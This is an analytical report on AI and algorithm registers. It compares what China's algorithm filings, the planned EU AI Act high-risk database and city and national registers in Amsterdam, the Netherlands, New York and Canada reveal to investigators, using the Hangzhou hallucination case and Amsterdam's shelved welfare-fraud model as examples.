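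Accounts differ on how much the filing counted. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, lists three grounds for the finding that the company had done enough to make its answers accurate. The service was an ordinary one for writing and looking things up, the model had completed the required national filings and assessments, and the company had proved that it used several layers of safeguards. A *Workers' Daily* commentary quoted in Li's *Can you sue AI for lying?* (2026) also gives the completed filing and safety assessment as a reason for the result. The Zhejiang Fazhi Bao account omits the filing and relies on the warnings and the retrieval system. The judgment would settle the matter, but it was still not public in February 2026. The filing was probably one supporting point among several,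 and the claim would have failed anyway because no loss was proved.

The filing was reasonable evidence of the company's conduct, because it showed that the company had submitted its model to the authorities and obtained their approval. It was much weaker evidence of care over accuracy, because the tests concentrate on forbidden content. The company could also point to a completed assessment, which the user was in a poor position to challenge because the public part of the filing would not have included the testers' questions or the model's answers.

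The filing did not include an explanation of the error, and the court did not need to give one. The software may have found no page about the college, an outdated page, or the right page, which the model then failed to use. An investigator could tell which only from the log of that conversation, including whatever the retrieval system returned. Rerunning the question would be a poor substitute because, as a judge of the court commented in Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, no output of such a system can be fully reproduced.

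The published accounts differ even on what the mistake was. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* describes an invented campus, whereas Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes an incorrect campus address. Liang advises providers to keep incident logs and dated versions of their warnings in case of litigation. Those records would have helped an investigator more than the filing, but they belong to the company.

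### Other Chinese cases

In April 2026 an office of Beijing's Communist Party committee published *科技法治典型案例集*, a collection of 46 technology cases from courts, prosecutors, regulators and lawyers. None is about a missing or false algorithm filing, but several show what evidence people used to establish how an algorithm had behaved.

One plaintiff suspected a ride-hailing platform of charging loyal customers more. Using three accounts under a single verified identity, he made 48 test bookings on identical routes in front of a notary. The accounts showed different prices and waiting times, but he lost at first instance and on appeal. The platform produced internal records to show that the cheapest account had qualified for a first-ride coupon. The appeal court accepted that discount as legitimate and attributed the small differences in waiting time to traffic. The plaintiff's tests established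 that prices and waiting times differed, but the explanation for the price difference came from the company's own data.

In a commentary in the Beijing collection, his lawyer calls on regulators to explore algorithm filing and outside audits. Filing rules covering dispatch algorithms had been in force for four years by then, which suggests that the filing had not helped him in practice. He could have learned from a public entry that the platform used an account's history to set prices, if the company had chosen to include it, but not which coupon applied to which account.

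In November 2021, another user asked a video app for his complete viewing history under China's personal information law. The company sent part of it 107 days later, on the eve of the first court hearing, with links instead of the titles he had requested. The courts ordered it to provide little more, although the appeal court criticised the delay and the company's mechanical replies. For someone investigating what a recommendation algorithm showed a particular person, such a request, though slow, still comes closer to providing the evidence than the filing does.

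Courts have examined AI models most closely in a dispute between companies. One app developer accused a rival of copying the AI model behind a filter that turns faces into cartoons. Both filters date from 2020, before companies had to file their algorithms. Technical experts compared the structure and internal data of the two models and found them very similar, and the rival could not produce records showing that it had developed its own. The court awarded 1.6 million yuan, including costs. The court needed access to the models themselves, which even the regulator does not get from an ordinary filing.

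A list of datasets filed at launch in the training-data field would not have included the pictures at issue in a copyright case over an image generator, because users uploaded them later. The pictures showed a famous cartoon character, and users trained small add-on models on them that produced lookalikes. The court held that the users were the direct infringers but that the platform had contributed by doing too little to prevent the infringement, and ordered the platform to pay 30,000 yuan.

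The collection also includes a case about a dataset registry that is useful to compare with Hangzhou. A company that had recorded 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech sued another for distributing 200 hours of it. The Beijing Internet Court accepted the first company's registration certificate as preliminary evidence that it held the data and had collected them lawfully, but allowed the other side to prove otherwise. Courts could treat algorithm filings the same way, counting a completed filing in the provider's favour until the plaintiff produced contrary evidence. For this to be fair, plaintiffs would need some access to the non-public part of the filing.

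### Is a thin record worth having?

Liu argues that filings ask for too little. The form is the same for every level of risk, and the answers are superficial. Officials check whether the paperwork is complete, not whether the algorithm is safe. Providers largely decide for themselves what to publish, so the public gets little useful information. Liu's objection to the checks applies less to the large-model filing, because the authorities do test the system, but the public sees no more of the results.

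Liu also asks whether a filing is meant to protect a provider, as advance proof that it met its obligations, or to help the authorities hold the provider responsible afterwards. A certificate is enough for the first purpose, but the second requires details that someone can later compare with what happened. Liu would prefer strict checks before launch. According to reports of the Hangzhou case, the filing served as a certificate and benefited the company.

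Sheehan and Du had offered a partial answer three years earlier. They agreed that the public entries were nearly empty, but argued that before the registry existed, officials did not know what information they lacked. Even a minimal record shows the regulator which algorithms matter and what it still doesn't know, and gives it "scaffolding" for further demands on companies. The large-model filing looks like an example, since within about two years the regulator had moved from asking for short descriptions to asking for test accounts and lists of blocked words. The argument applies only to readers who can make such demands, which journalists and injured users cannot.

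The table compares both procedures on the seven questions. The non-public column lists the information requested in the forms and guides, some of which a provider may have given only briefly or not at all.

| Question | Public part | Non-public part |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System and responsibility | Provider, name of the algorithm or service, filing number | Company registration details; the person responsible for algorithm security |
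| 2. Version | Nothing | Version number and launch date, if the provider has kept them up to date |
| 3. Purpose and data | A sentence or two on purpose; sometimes the main inputs | Use of biometric or identity data; names and sources of training datasets, possibly blank |
| 4. Known risks and tests | Nothing | Security self-assessment; for large models, also test questions and the authorities' own tests |
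| 5. Input and output in this case | Nothing | Nothing in the filing; the regulator can ask for records during an inspection |
| 6. People and safeguards | Occasionally an outline, such as when human reviewers step in | Security procedures; for large models, blocked keywords and accounts with and without filters; nothing on how they worked in this case |
| 7. Other uses | Where the provider uses the algorithm in its own products | Linked products and functions; for registered applications, probably the filed model they rely on |

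## Reading an entry in the EU database of high-risk systems

The EU database of high-risk systems is not yet in operation, so no company can point to an entry in it the way the company in the Hangzhou case could point to a filing completed before the dispute. For now, the only way to judge the database is to compare the fields listed in the law with the seven questions and try those fields on an invented case.

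### A prototype with test entries

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. The official text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the main requirements to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

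The Omnibus did not postpone Article 49, which requires registration. Henning (2026) pointed out in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* that companies might therefore have to register from 2 August 2026, about a year before the Commission expected to have a database. The duty probably has no practical effect yet. The rules defining high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and the amended Article 111 exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly.

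A prototype of the database is already online. Its home page, the European Commission's *High-Risk AI Systems Database*, describes it as the official database but also labels it "POC", for proof of concept. The Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page lists 23 systems, and its *Deployments* page lists 22 uses of them. These entries look like test data, and nothing on the first page of either list looks like an early registration by a real company. One deployment lists a Stockholm border agency as the user of a farm-monitoring system. The entry *HRAIS-182947* is for a recruitment system called "AI_BIAS", whose deployer is "six-seven" and whose operating logic is "radom selection".

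The prototype shows how an entry might look. Each system has a registration number, and its page names the deployers that have registered their use of it. The recruitment entry has no version number, date or record of earlier wording. Its components and functions field includes "Grok 4.5 model", so a provider could use that field to name the underlying model, though the law does not require this.

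### What providers and public bodies enter

Article 49, as Springlex's *Article 49 Registration* (2024) reproduces it, requires a provider to register itself as well as its system. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* lists what the provider has to enter and keep up to date:

- its name, address and contact details, and those of its EU representative if it has one;
- the system's trade name and any other "unambiguous reference" that makes it identifiable and traceable;
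- its intended purpose, and the components and functions it supports;
- a "basic and concise" description of the data it uses and its operating logic;
- its status, such as on the market, withdrawn or recalled;
- the member states where it is available;
- the certificate, if an independent body had to assess the system;
- a copy of the declaration of conformity, in which the provider declares that the system meets the Act's requirements;
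- the instructions for use.

The descriptive fields could contain as little detail as Youku's. The last two items are documents, and they may be more useful than the rest. Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions to cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. The public could therefore learn something about known risks and safeguards (the fourth and sixth questions), which the public part of a Chinese filing barely covers. However, the words "where appropriate" leave the provider some room to omit the performance figures for particular groups, which matter most.

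An entry has no version field. A provider could include a version number in the "unambiguous reference", but it could also register a product once and keep the same name through years of updates.

According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, providers will have to prove their identity before they can register a system. The page mentions no review of the information they enter. The penalties are much heavier than in China. A provider that fails to register a high-risk system can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

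Public authorities that use a listed system make their own, shorter entry. It gives their name and contact details, links to the provider's entry, and summarises their assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. It also summarises their data protection assessment if they had to make one. Authorities may not use a listed system that its provider has failed to register. If a similar entry requirement had covered DUO, the agency would have needed to summarise a privacy assessment, which it did not have.

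Private deployers may register voluntarily, according to a recital (an explanatory passage) in the Act that the Future of Life Institute reproduces. A bank or an employer has little obvious reason to do so.

### Systems that providers judge not to be high-risk

A system can have a listed use and still be exempt from the high-risk rules. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* gives two examples: systems that perform a narrow procedural task and systems that refine work a person has already completed. The provider decides whether its system is exempt, but Article 49(2) still requires it to register the system so that others can see it has claimed the exemption.

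In November 2025 the Commission proposed deleting that duty. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, reported in *Reject the proposals to undermine transparency in the AI Act* that 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals had signed a letter against the deletion. The signatories objected that it would let a provider avoid registration merely by claiming that its system was not high-risk. Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, and the final law kept the duty.

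The final law shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to summarise their grounds for considering the system not high-risk, or list the member states where it is available. They still have to name themselves and the system, describe its purpose, give its status and state which of the legal conditions for exemption they rely on. Recital 22, in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, gives reducing costs as the reason for the cut. It adds that providers must still document their assessment and that national authorities should be able to request it.

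Omitting these details saves a provider little time, because one that has written the assessment could summarise it in a few minutes. The omission hurts people who cannot demand the full document. A journalist, for example, could see that a provider relies on the "narrow procedural task" condition but not why, and would have to work out from other sources where the system is in use.

Even so, the shortened entry could be good evidence of a false classification. Under the Act, a system in a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people, meaning it uses personal data to evaluate them automatically. If a provider registered a tool that "scores job applicants" but relied on the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, an authority could see the conflict from the entry alone. It could fine the provider for misclassifying the tool to avoid the high-risk requirements.

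### Police, border and infrastructure systems

Only the Commission and the national authorities that supervise the systems can read the closed section, which covers systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. For most of these systems, the supervisor will be a data protection authority or a similarly independent body. If one of these systems wrongly flags someone at a border, that person cannot find out from the database that the system exists.

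The entries in this section are also shorter. *Annex II*, by Statewatch, an organisation that monitors civil liberties in Europe, marks the fields that do not apply. The provider leaves out the description of data and operating logic, the certificate, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. A police force leaves out the summaries of its impact assessments. A provider that claims its system is exempt from the high-risk rules also leaves out the condition it relies on.

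An authority that opens a border-control entry will therefore see less than any member of the public can about a hiring tool. Concern about helping people evade controls could justify closing the section to the public, but it is a weaker reason to shorten a record that only supervisors can read, unless the fear is that the database will leak. The authority can still demand the missing documents from the provider, but it has to know that it needs them.

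AI systems for critical infrastructure are registered nationally instead of in the EU database. These are safety components in road traffic, in critical digital infrastructure and in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 49 covers their registration in one sentence, which does not specify the fields an entry must contain or who may read it. If the same faulty component were controlling traffic lights in three countries, an investigator might have to search three registers with different contents. AI in regulated products is also outside the database, unless the product falls within a listed use.

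### The records that stay outside

Most of what an investigator needs will be in records that the Act requires but that are not in the database. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out these requirements. The Omnibus barely changed those on logs and incident reports.

High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act specifies what logs must contain at a minimum only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. For other systems, the logs must help people spot risks and monitor operation, so it is unclear whether a hiring tool must record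 why it gave an applicant a particular score.

The provider must keep the **technical documentation** for ten years after the system goes on the market. It includes the system's version and its relation to earlier versions, the origin of the training data, the design choices, dated and signed test reports, and the changes made over the system's life. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. An investigator would find most of the answers to the second, third and fourth questions in this documentation.

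**Serious-incident reports.** Under Article 73, which the Future of Life Institute also reproduces, providers report serious incidents to the authorities. The definition covers:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must report as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is normally due no later than 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for infrastructure disruption or an infringement that harms people across several member states. A provider may send an incomplete first report to meet the deadline. Deployers who identify a serious incident must tell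 the provider immediately, and then the authorities.

The latest Commission guidance on these reports appears to be a draft. In September 2025, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* announced the draft, which came with definitions, practical examples and a form for providers. The Commission intended the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance*. Article 73 has the same timing problem as Article 49, because it took effect before the rules that define the systems it covers.

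Annex VIII has no field for incidents. A reader of the public database might see that a system's status had changed to "recalled" but would not learn why.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate it. The provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities. It does not need their permission, however, and an ordinary update that it installs before anyone notices the incident can lawfully destroy the same evidence.

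**Powers to demand records.** The national market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, can obtain the provider's documentation, training and testing data sets, and any logs the provider controls. It can obtain source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can ask the authority for documents, and under the Omnibus the authority must get them from the provider or deployer where necessary. If the documents do not settle the matter, these bodies can ask the authority to organise a technical test.

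### An older applicant in March 2028

In an invented case, a 58-year-old payroll clerk applies for a job at a private haulage company in Austria on 6 March 2028 and is rejected the same evening. The company ranks applicants with a tool that a Danish software firm put on the market in January 2028. In February the firm updated the tool to favour recent qualifications, so the year of graduation began to act as a proxy for age. The firm had tested the update for differences between men and women but not between age groups. The recruiters looked only at the top 30 applicants, and the clerk was not among them.

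The tool belongs in the database because European Commission guidance on classification treats automated tools that match and rank job candidates as high-risk. The haulage company must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system on them, but the Act does not clearly oblige it to name the product. The clerk therefore starts, like the translator, with a company name that the database does not list. A search for recruitment systems might return hundreds of results. A better first step is to ask the company to explain the tool's role in the decision, which the Act entitles the clerk to do, and to request the product's name in the same letter.

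Once the clerk has the name, they can read the entry. The table compares the entry with what the Austrian authority could find out, and with what would be lost if nobody asked before the logs expired.

| Question | Public entry | What the authority could obtain | Effect of losing the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. System and responsibility | The Danish firm, its contact details and the tool's name and reference; not the haulage company | The contract between the two companies | None |
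| 2. Version | Nothing, unless the firm put a version number in the reference | The record of the February update | Harder to prove that the update was already running for this customer |
| 3. Purpose and data | Ranking of applicants; CVs and job descriptions as inputs | Training data and design documents | None |
| 4. Known risks and tests | Accuracy and perhaps results for some groups, in the instructions | Full test reports, which omit age | None |
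| 5. Input and output in this case | Nothing | The clerk's score and rank, if the log recorded them | The score and rank are gone; the CV may survive in the company's files |
| 6. People and safeguards | How recruiters were supposed to supervise the tool | Interviews, and any record of which applications they opened | Only the recruiters' memories remain |
| 7. Other uses | The countries where the tool is available; any public bodies that use it | The firm's customer list | The customers remain known, but not how many older applicants each rejected |

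The clerk might easily ask too late. One rejection proves little, and most people who receive one apply elsewhere. Suppose the clerk becomes suspicious only in October, after several former colleagues of the same age describe the same experience. If both companies kept their logs for the minimum six months, they could lawfully have deleted the record of the March application on 6 September.

An incident report would probably not have saved the logs. EU law prohibits age discrimination in employment, so the case appears to fit the definition of a serious incident. But the 15-day reporting period starts only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, and neither company had compared the results by age.

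With the logs gone, the Austrian equality body could still ask for a test. The testers could submit pairs of CVs that differed only in the year of graduation and compare the scores. But they would need the February version, and the ten-year rule covers documents, not working copies of old models. If the Danish firm had since replaced that version and kept no copy, a test of the current tool might find nothing wrong.

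A successful test would show that the tool put older applicants at a disadvantage, but not the clerk's own rank or whether the clerk would have reached the top 30 without the update. That might be enough in court, because EU equality law requires an employer to disprove discrimination once the claimant has established facts that suggest it. An investigator would need more evidence to count the people affected or to learn whether any recruiter had noticed the pattern and overridden the tool.

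If someone had complained early, the authority could have demanded the logs in April, while they still existed. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office an explicit power to make companies retain data and documents, but only for the systems it supervises. Those include most tools whose provider also makes the underlying general-purpose model. If the Danish firm had built its tool on another company's model, the national authority would handle the case and would have to rely on its general powers or on national law to stop the deletion.

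### What the entry would be good for

The best argument for the database is the usefulness of its most routine fields. Suppose the Austrian authority traces the fault to the February update. The entry shows that the tool is available in, say, nine countries, so the authority can warn its counterparts there without waiting for the Danish firm to reply. The unique reference would help all nine look for the same product, even if resellers had given it different names. If a provider were based outside the EU, the entry would also name a representative within it whom the authorities could contact.

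These fields would be quick to fill in and fairly easy to check. An investigator could use them to answer the first question well and the seventh in part, without having to reconstruct the information from contracts after the harm. If a public employer had used the tool, its own entry would also include a summary of what it had expected to go wrong.

The attached instructions could become evidence, like the provider's declaration in the loan case, but the clerk's lawyer would need them as they stood in March. Providers must keep their entries up to date, and Annex VIII does not require the database to show earlier wording, so it would be sensible to save a copy on the day of the first search.

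### What the entry would miss

The main objection is that, as with GPT-4o and Grok, the entry could be the same before and after the update that caused the harm. The entry would help an investigator find the Danish firm, but the rest of the inquiry would depend on records that may be kept for only six months.

The database might also have no entry for the tool. If the Danish firm had launched it in November 2027 instead of January 2028, the high-risk rules would apply only if its design changed significantly after 2 December. Lawyers could argue for a long time about whether the February update counted. If it did not, the firm would have had no duty under the Act to register the tool, keep logs or report the incident. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that this timetable gives companies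 an incentive to put their riskier systems on the market early.

The exemption has no end date for tools that only private companies use. For older systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Until then, an investigator who finds no entry will first have to find out when the system went on sale and how much it has changed since. The provider holds most of the records that could show this.

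## Reading a city or government algorithm register

The EU database still holds only test entries, but city and government algorithm registers have real ones, some several years old. The public bodies that write these entries are usually subject to freedom-of-information laws, so an investigator can request an agency's records and compare them with its entry.

### Amsterdam and Helsinki

Visitors to the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers of 2020 could read a quick overview of a system, open a more detailed description and send feedback. The City of Amsterdam (2021) presented the feedback option as a way for residents to take part in building "human-centered algorithms".

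Both registers were small in mid-2021. Helsinki's listed five systems, mainly chatbots. Amsterdam's listed three: one for parking control, one that sorted complaints about public space, and one that estimated whether a home was being let illegally to tourists. Amsterdam had dropped two other entries from the list that year. One was for a crowd-monitoring system that used gait recognition to check whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic. Anyone searching only the list would have missed that entry, but Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, found it elsewhere on the website. They found no explanation for its removal.

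By December 2022, each city's register had seven entries. Douwe Schmidt, a data ethicist for the city of Amsterdam, said it had "a lot of hidden algorithms" that staff found hard to unearth and explain (Wray, 2022, *Cities confront the challenges of algorithm transparency*).

### The Dutch form, field by field

The interior ministry's guide to the national register's form, Ministerie van BZK's *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (2024), explains each field. These matter most to an investigator:

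- **Purpose and impact:** what the organisation wants to achieve, and how people come into contact with the algorithm when it works properly.
- **Considerations:** the advantages and disadvantages, the alternatives, and why the organisation thinks the use is justified.
- **Human intervention:** how staff use, check and adjust the output.
- **Risk management:** the risks the organisation has identified and what it does about them.
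- **Legal basis:** the law behind the process in which the algorithm has a part.
- **Data:** what the algorithm uses, or what its developers used to build it, with sources where possible.
- **Technical design:** the input, method and output, and whether the algorithm learns by itself.
- **Begin and end dates:** the months in which use started and stopped.
- **Impact assessment:** the names of any assessments, with a link if the organisation has published them.

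The form also asks for the supplier and, where one exists, a link to the source code. It covers far more than the public part of a Chinese filing, especially on risks and human oversight. But an organisation has to fill in only six of the fields that readers see: name, short description, organisation, status, contact details and category. If it leaves one of the more important optional fields blank, the page shows "field not filled in". The page leaves out less important fields when they are blank, including the link to the impact assessment and the explanation of why an organisation skipped one.

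The form has no field for the version, the logs or past incidents. Organisations may also leave out algorithms they no longer use, although people often complain about a decision long after it was made. An organisation can enter its own internal reference number, which would be convenient to quote in a records request, but the website never displays it. The ministry dropped a national identification number from the form. The register's data had a column for appeal procedures in mid-2023, but the current form has no field for them.

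Each organisation files its own entry, even for a product that many others use. An investigator can find other users by searching for the supplier's name, if those organisations filled in that field. Since early 2024, suppliers have also provided templates that their customers can copy, according to the Algorithm Register's *Release notes* (2024). Matching text therefore helps investigators trace a product across municipalities. But copied text is weaker evidence of how a particular municipality uses the product, because the supplier may have written it before that municipality bought the product.

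The Dutch register has a clear advantage over the planned EU database because its web archive, updated daily, lets readers look up earlier wording. According to the March 2024 release notes, the archive was "working properly again", so it may have gaps.

### New York and Canada

New York City publishes a yearly list instead of a register that agencies update throughout the year. Its first summary, in 2020, covered "high priority" tools, meaning those built with AI or machine learning and those that collect or analyse personally identifying information. The holder of a new post, Algorithms Management and Policy Officer, started the reporting, but the next mayor's administration moved the work to the Office of Data Analytics. The city's technology chief told Wray that an office of one or two people could not manage the workload. The head of data analytics said the city was still struggling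 to decide what counts as an algorithm, since even sorting a spreadsheet could qualify.

A yearly list suits systems that change slowly better than it suits a chatbot. In 2024 journalists found that the city's MyCity chatbot was giving business owners unlawful advice. They could discover this by asking it questions because it was open to the public. Whether or not the city had listed the chatbot, they could not have learned from a summary how it would answer. As in the Hangzhou case, an investigator would have needed the conversation logs to explain the errors.

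Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. It describes 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. Each entry has an ID, which the public Dutch entries lack, and fields for the system's status, date, users, developer, vendor, capabilities, data sources and results. Another field records whether the system involves "personal information banks", the government's official descriptions of the personal data a department holds. This could help someone request their own file.

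Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, read all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The descriptions concentrated on technical functions and efficiency. They contained much less about how officials use their own judgement, what training they receive and how they handle uncertain output, so much of the sixth question, on people and safeguards, goes unanswered. The researchers studied the register's wording and did not observe the systems in use, so a department may have good safeguards that it never described. Canadian agencies must also complete a separate impact assessment for automated decision systems, which would be a good document for an investigator to look for next.

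### What users wanted

In May and June 2023, the team behind the Dutch register held 43 interviews with 50 people, including eight interviews with supervisory bodies and two with journalists. ICTU's *Doelgroepenanalyse Algoritmeregister* (2023) does not report what either group wanted, because the researcher saw no relevant differences between the nine groups of users and analysed all the answers together. Two interviews would in any case have been too few to generalise about what journalists want.

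The combined answers still include several requests that would help an investigation:

| Wish or concern | People who raised it |
|---|---|
| Make registration compulsory and link entries to other records, such as the record of personal data processing | 27 |
| Poor or inconsistent answers in fields that organisations fill in themselves | 19 |
| Empty fields, such as legal basis and contact details | 18 |
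| Publish the algorithm's code | 13 |
| Show the decision rules and how the algorithm used a person's own data | 13 |
| Name the algorithm in the decision letter | 8 |

Few people wanted a reference in the decision letter, but it would probably help an injured person most. ICTU noted that people with a problem often know the organisation but not the algorithm's name. Twenty people wondered whether the register should describe whole chains of decisions instead of single algorithms. That would be an improvement for investigators, because at DUO the manual selection widened the disparity that the algorithm had started. Seven people thought the register was not yet very useful to supervisory bodies, and eight said the same about journalists, specialists, campaign groups and administrators.

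### How well agencies filled in the form

Janssen (2023), in *Data quality analysis for the Dutch Algorithm register*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, found that organisations had filled in "typed" fields correctly only 15% of the time on average. Typed fields are those whose format a computer can check. The thesis tested four of them:

| Field | Correct |
|---|---|
| Date | 10.26% |
| Web address | 8.55% |
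| Email address | 22.22% |
| Type of algorithm | 23.93% |

These four figures actually average about 16%. The test also seems to have counted blanks as errors, which makes the figures look worse than they are. Organisations left the web address out of 88.89% of entries. Another 8.55% of entries had an address in the right format, which is about three-quarters of the 11.11% that had any address. The main problem was missing information, and across the whole register about 55% of fields were empty.

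The test could not show whether the answers were true. For example, a correctly formatted date can be wrong by a year. Janssen found an entry where the algorithm did not use the national population register according to one box, but did according to the explanation next to it. An investigator can spot such a contradiction by reading the entry, but needs outside evidence to detect a false statement that is consistent with the rest of the text.

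The ministry has since fixed some of the causes. The status field, which used to accept free text such as "active" or "working", now offers three options. Contact details are compulsory. Since December 2023 the web form has shown editors an error message when they leave certain fields empty or incomplete. New entries have had to use the current form since February 2024, but older entries could stay in the old format. Nobody appears to have repeated the thesis's test, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

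Blank fields are still easy to find. The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page lists a face-comparison tool that helps staff detect people using a lookalike's identity. The city labels the tool "impactful" and says it is in use, but the impact assessment field is empty. The city may still have made an assessment, since people in the 2023 interviews knew of privacy assessments that organisations had carried out but not mentioned in their entries. A journalist who sees the blank can ask the city whether an assessment exists.

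### Ten cities and their privacy assessments

*Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025) is a study by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom of how the country's ten largest municipalities comply with privacy law. Bagchi first counted each city's entries in the national register and looked at news reports and the cities' own statements. She then filed records requests for impact assessments and bias analyses, but only for algorithms used for risk profiling and fraud detection in social services and enforcement.

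| City | Entries | Response to the records request |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | Released documents, three to four months late |
| Utrecht | 41 | Released documents, three to four months late |
| The Hague | 37 | Nothing in time for the study |
| Rotterdam | 18 | Published some documents after seven months, too late for the study |
| Groningen | 15 | Released documents within weeks |
| Tilburg | 13 | Had no impact assessments |
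| Eindhoven | 2 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Almere | 1 | Said it used no such algorithms |
| Breda | 0 | Nothing in time for the study |
| Nijmegen | 0 | Released documents on time |

The number of entries did not reliably predict what a city would disclose. Nijmegen had registered nothing but was the only city to meet the legal deadline. Breda had also registered nothing, although the news platform Follow the Money had reported in 2024 that the city looked for fraud by combining data on residents of poor neighbourhoods without a legal basis. In the end, Bagchi could examine documents on 11 algorithms from four cities.

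The register helped most with Tilburg. The city had published 13 entries and told Bits of Freedom that it used some algorithms of the kind in the request, but it had no impact assessment for any of them. The entries showed that Tilburg could describe its algorithms publicly, which made the missing assessments harder to excuse. The entries alone do not show that the city broke the law, because none of them was for profiling or fraud detection.

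The released documents revealed far more than the entries did. Amsterdam's DIAfragma system combines data about poor households so that the city can offer them help. Its entry lists a privacy assessment and an ethics document called "The Ethical Guide". Minutes of the discussion behind that guide show officials saying they were still looking for a legal basis and were ahead of the legislator. Bagchi regards this as knowingly breaking the law. The register's question about legal basis covers the process as a whole, so answering it would not necessarily have exposed the problem. As she points out, a legal basis for a process does not automatically cover an algorithm within it.

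### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how a group of investigative journalists examined the model for eight months. They began with a records request in early 2023, and the city promptly released the code and technical documentation. They never mention the Dutch register in describing their method.

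Privacy law prevented the city from releasing data on individual applicants, so the journalists designed tests that the city ran on its own computers. The journalists received only totals for groups such as men and women or Dutch and non-Dutch citizens. They had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. Still, the totals covered the model before and after a major correction and in a live trial, so the journalists could see how the bias changed from one version to the next.

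The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant and flagged anyone with a risk score above 0.56. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. In the first version, this was 17.68% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70% for Dutch applicants. By another common measure, the share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged, the error rate was higher for Dutch applicants (39.60%) than for non-Dutch applicants (33.33%).

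The city reduced the first gap by giving some past cases more weight in the training data and others less. When it tried the model on real applications in the summer of 2023, new biases appeared. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than the old process at finding applications that deserved investigation. In November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving the project.

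The model's entry in the Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, says that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, but doesn't specify the measure. It also says that the model judges applications better than staff do and reduces unnecessary investigations. These claims may well have been fair summaries of the tests before the trial, but the trial contradicted them. The entry marks the system as out of use but gives no results, and its text still says that the city will decide after the trial whether the new method is better.

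The dates are unreliable too. The begin date is blank, and the entry places the trial between April and July 2023, whereas Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The page gives its last change as 10 September 2025, almost two years after the city shelved the model. More than fifty of Amsterdam's entries show a change between 9 and 17 September that year, which looks like a bulk edit, so the date does not show that anyone rechecked the fairness claim. A lawyer who wanted to prove what the city said in 2023 would need an archived copy.

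An investigator could still have used the entry to identify the responsible city, the main types of data and the planned human checks, and to find a link to the privacy assessment. That would be enough to write a good records request. But someone who read only the entry would have had the wrong idea of how the model performed.

### Accountability or its appearance

The philosopher Luciano Floridi welcomed the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers in an editorial letter less than a month after their launch. According to Cath and Jansen, who quote the letter, he saw AI as a "utility" for managing complex cities and hoped for a culture in which users "can watch and hence determine the behaviour of AI services". He also thought cities could easily add more services to the registers.

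Cath and Jansen replied that this was premature. The registers were voluntary, tiny and limited to the cities' own systems, so Amsterdam's parking entry left out the scanning cars that private companies operated on the same streets. Welfare and policing, where algorithms had done the most harm, were missing, and Cath and Jansen thought cities were unlikely to add them. They feared that registers would make AI look harmless and encourage what they called "ethics theater". Their larger complaint was that the registers did not address whether cities should use these systems at all.

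Both sides' predictions about which systems would appear were partly wrong. Schmidt's remarks show that adding systems was slow and difficult, but Amsterdam did eventually publish entries on its welfare-fraud model and on a programme for people it considers at high risk of offending. Bagchi found that the second entry does not make clear which algorithm the programme uses, so it fits Cath and Jansen's criticism better than their prediction.

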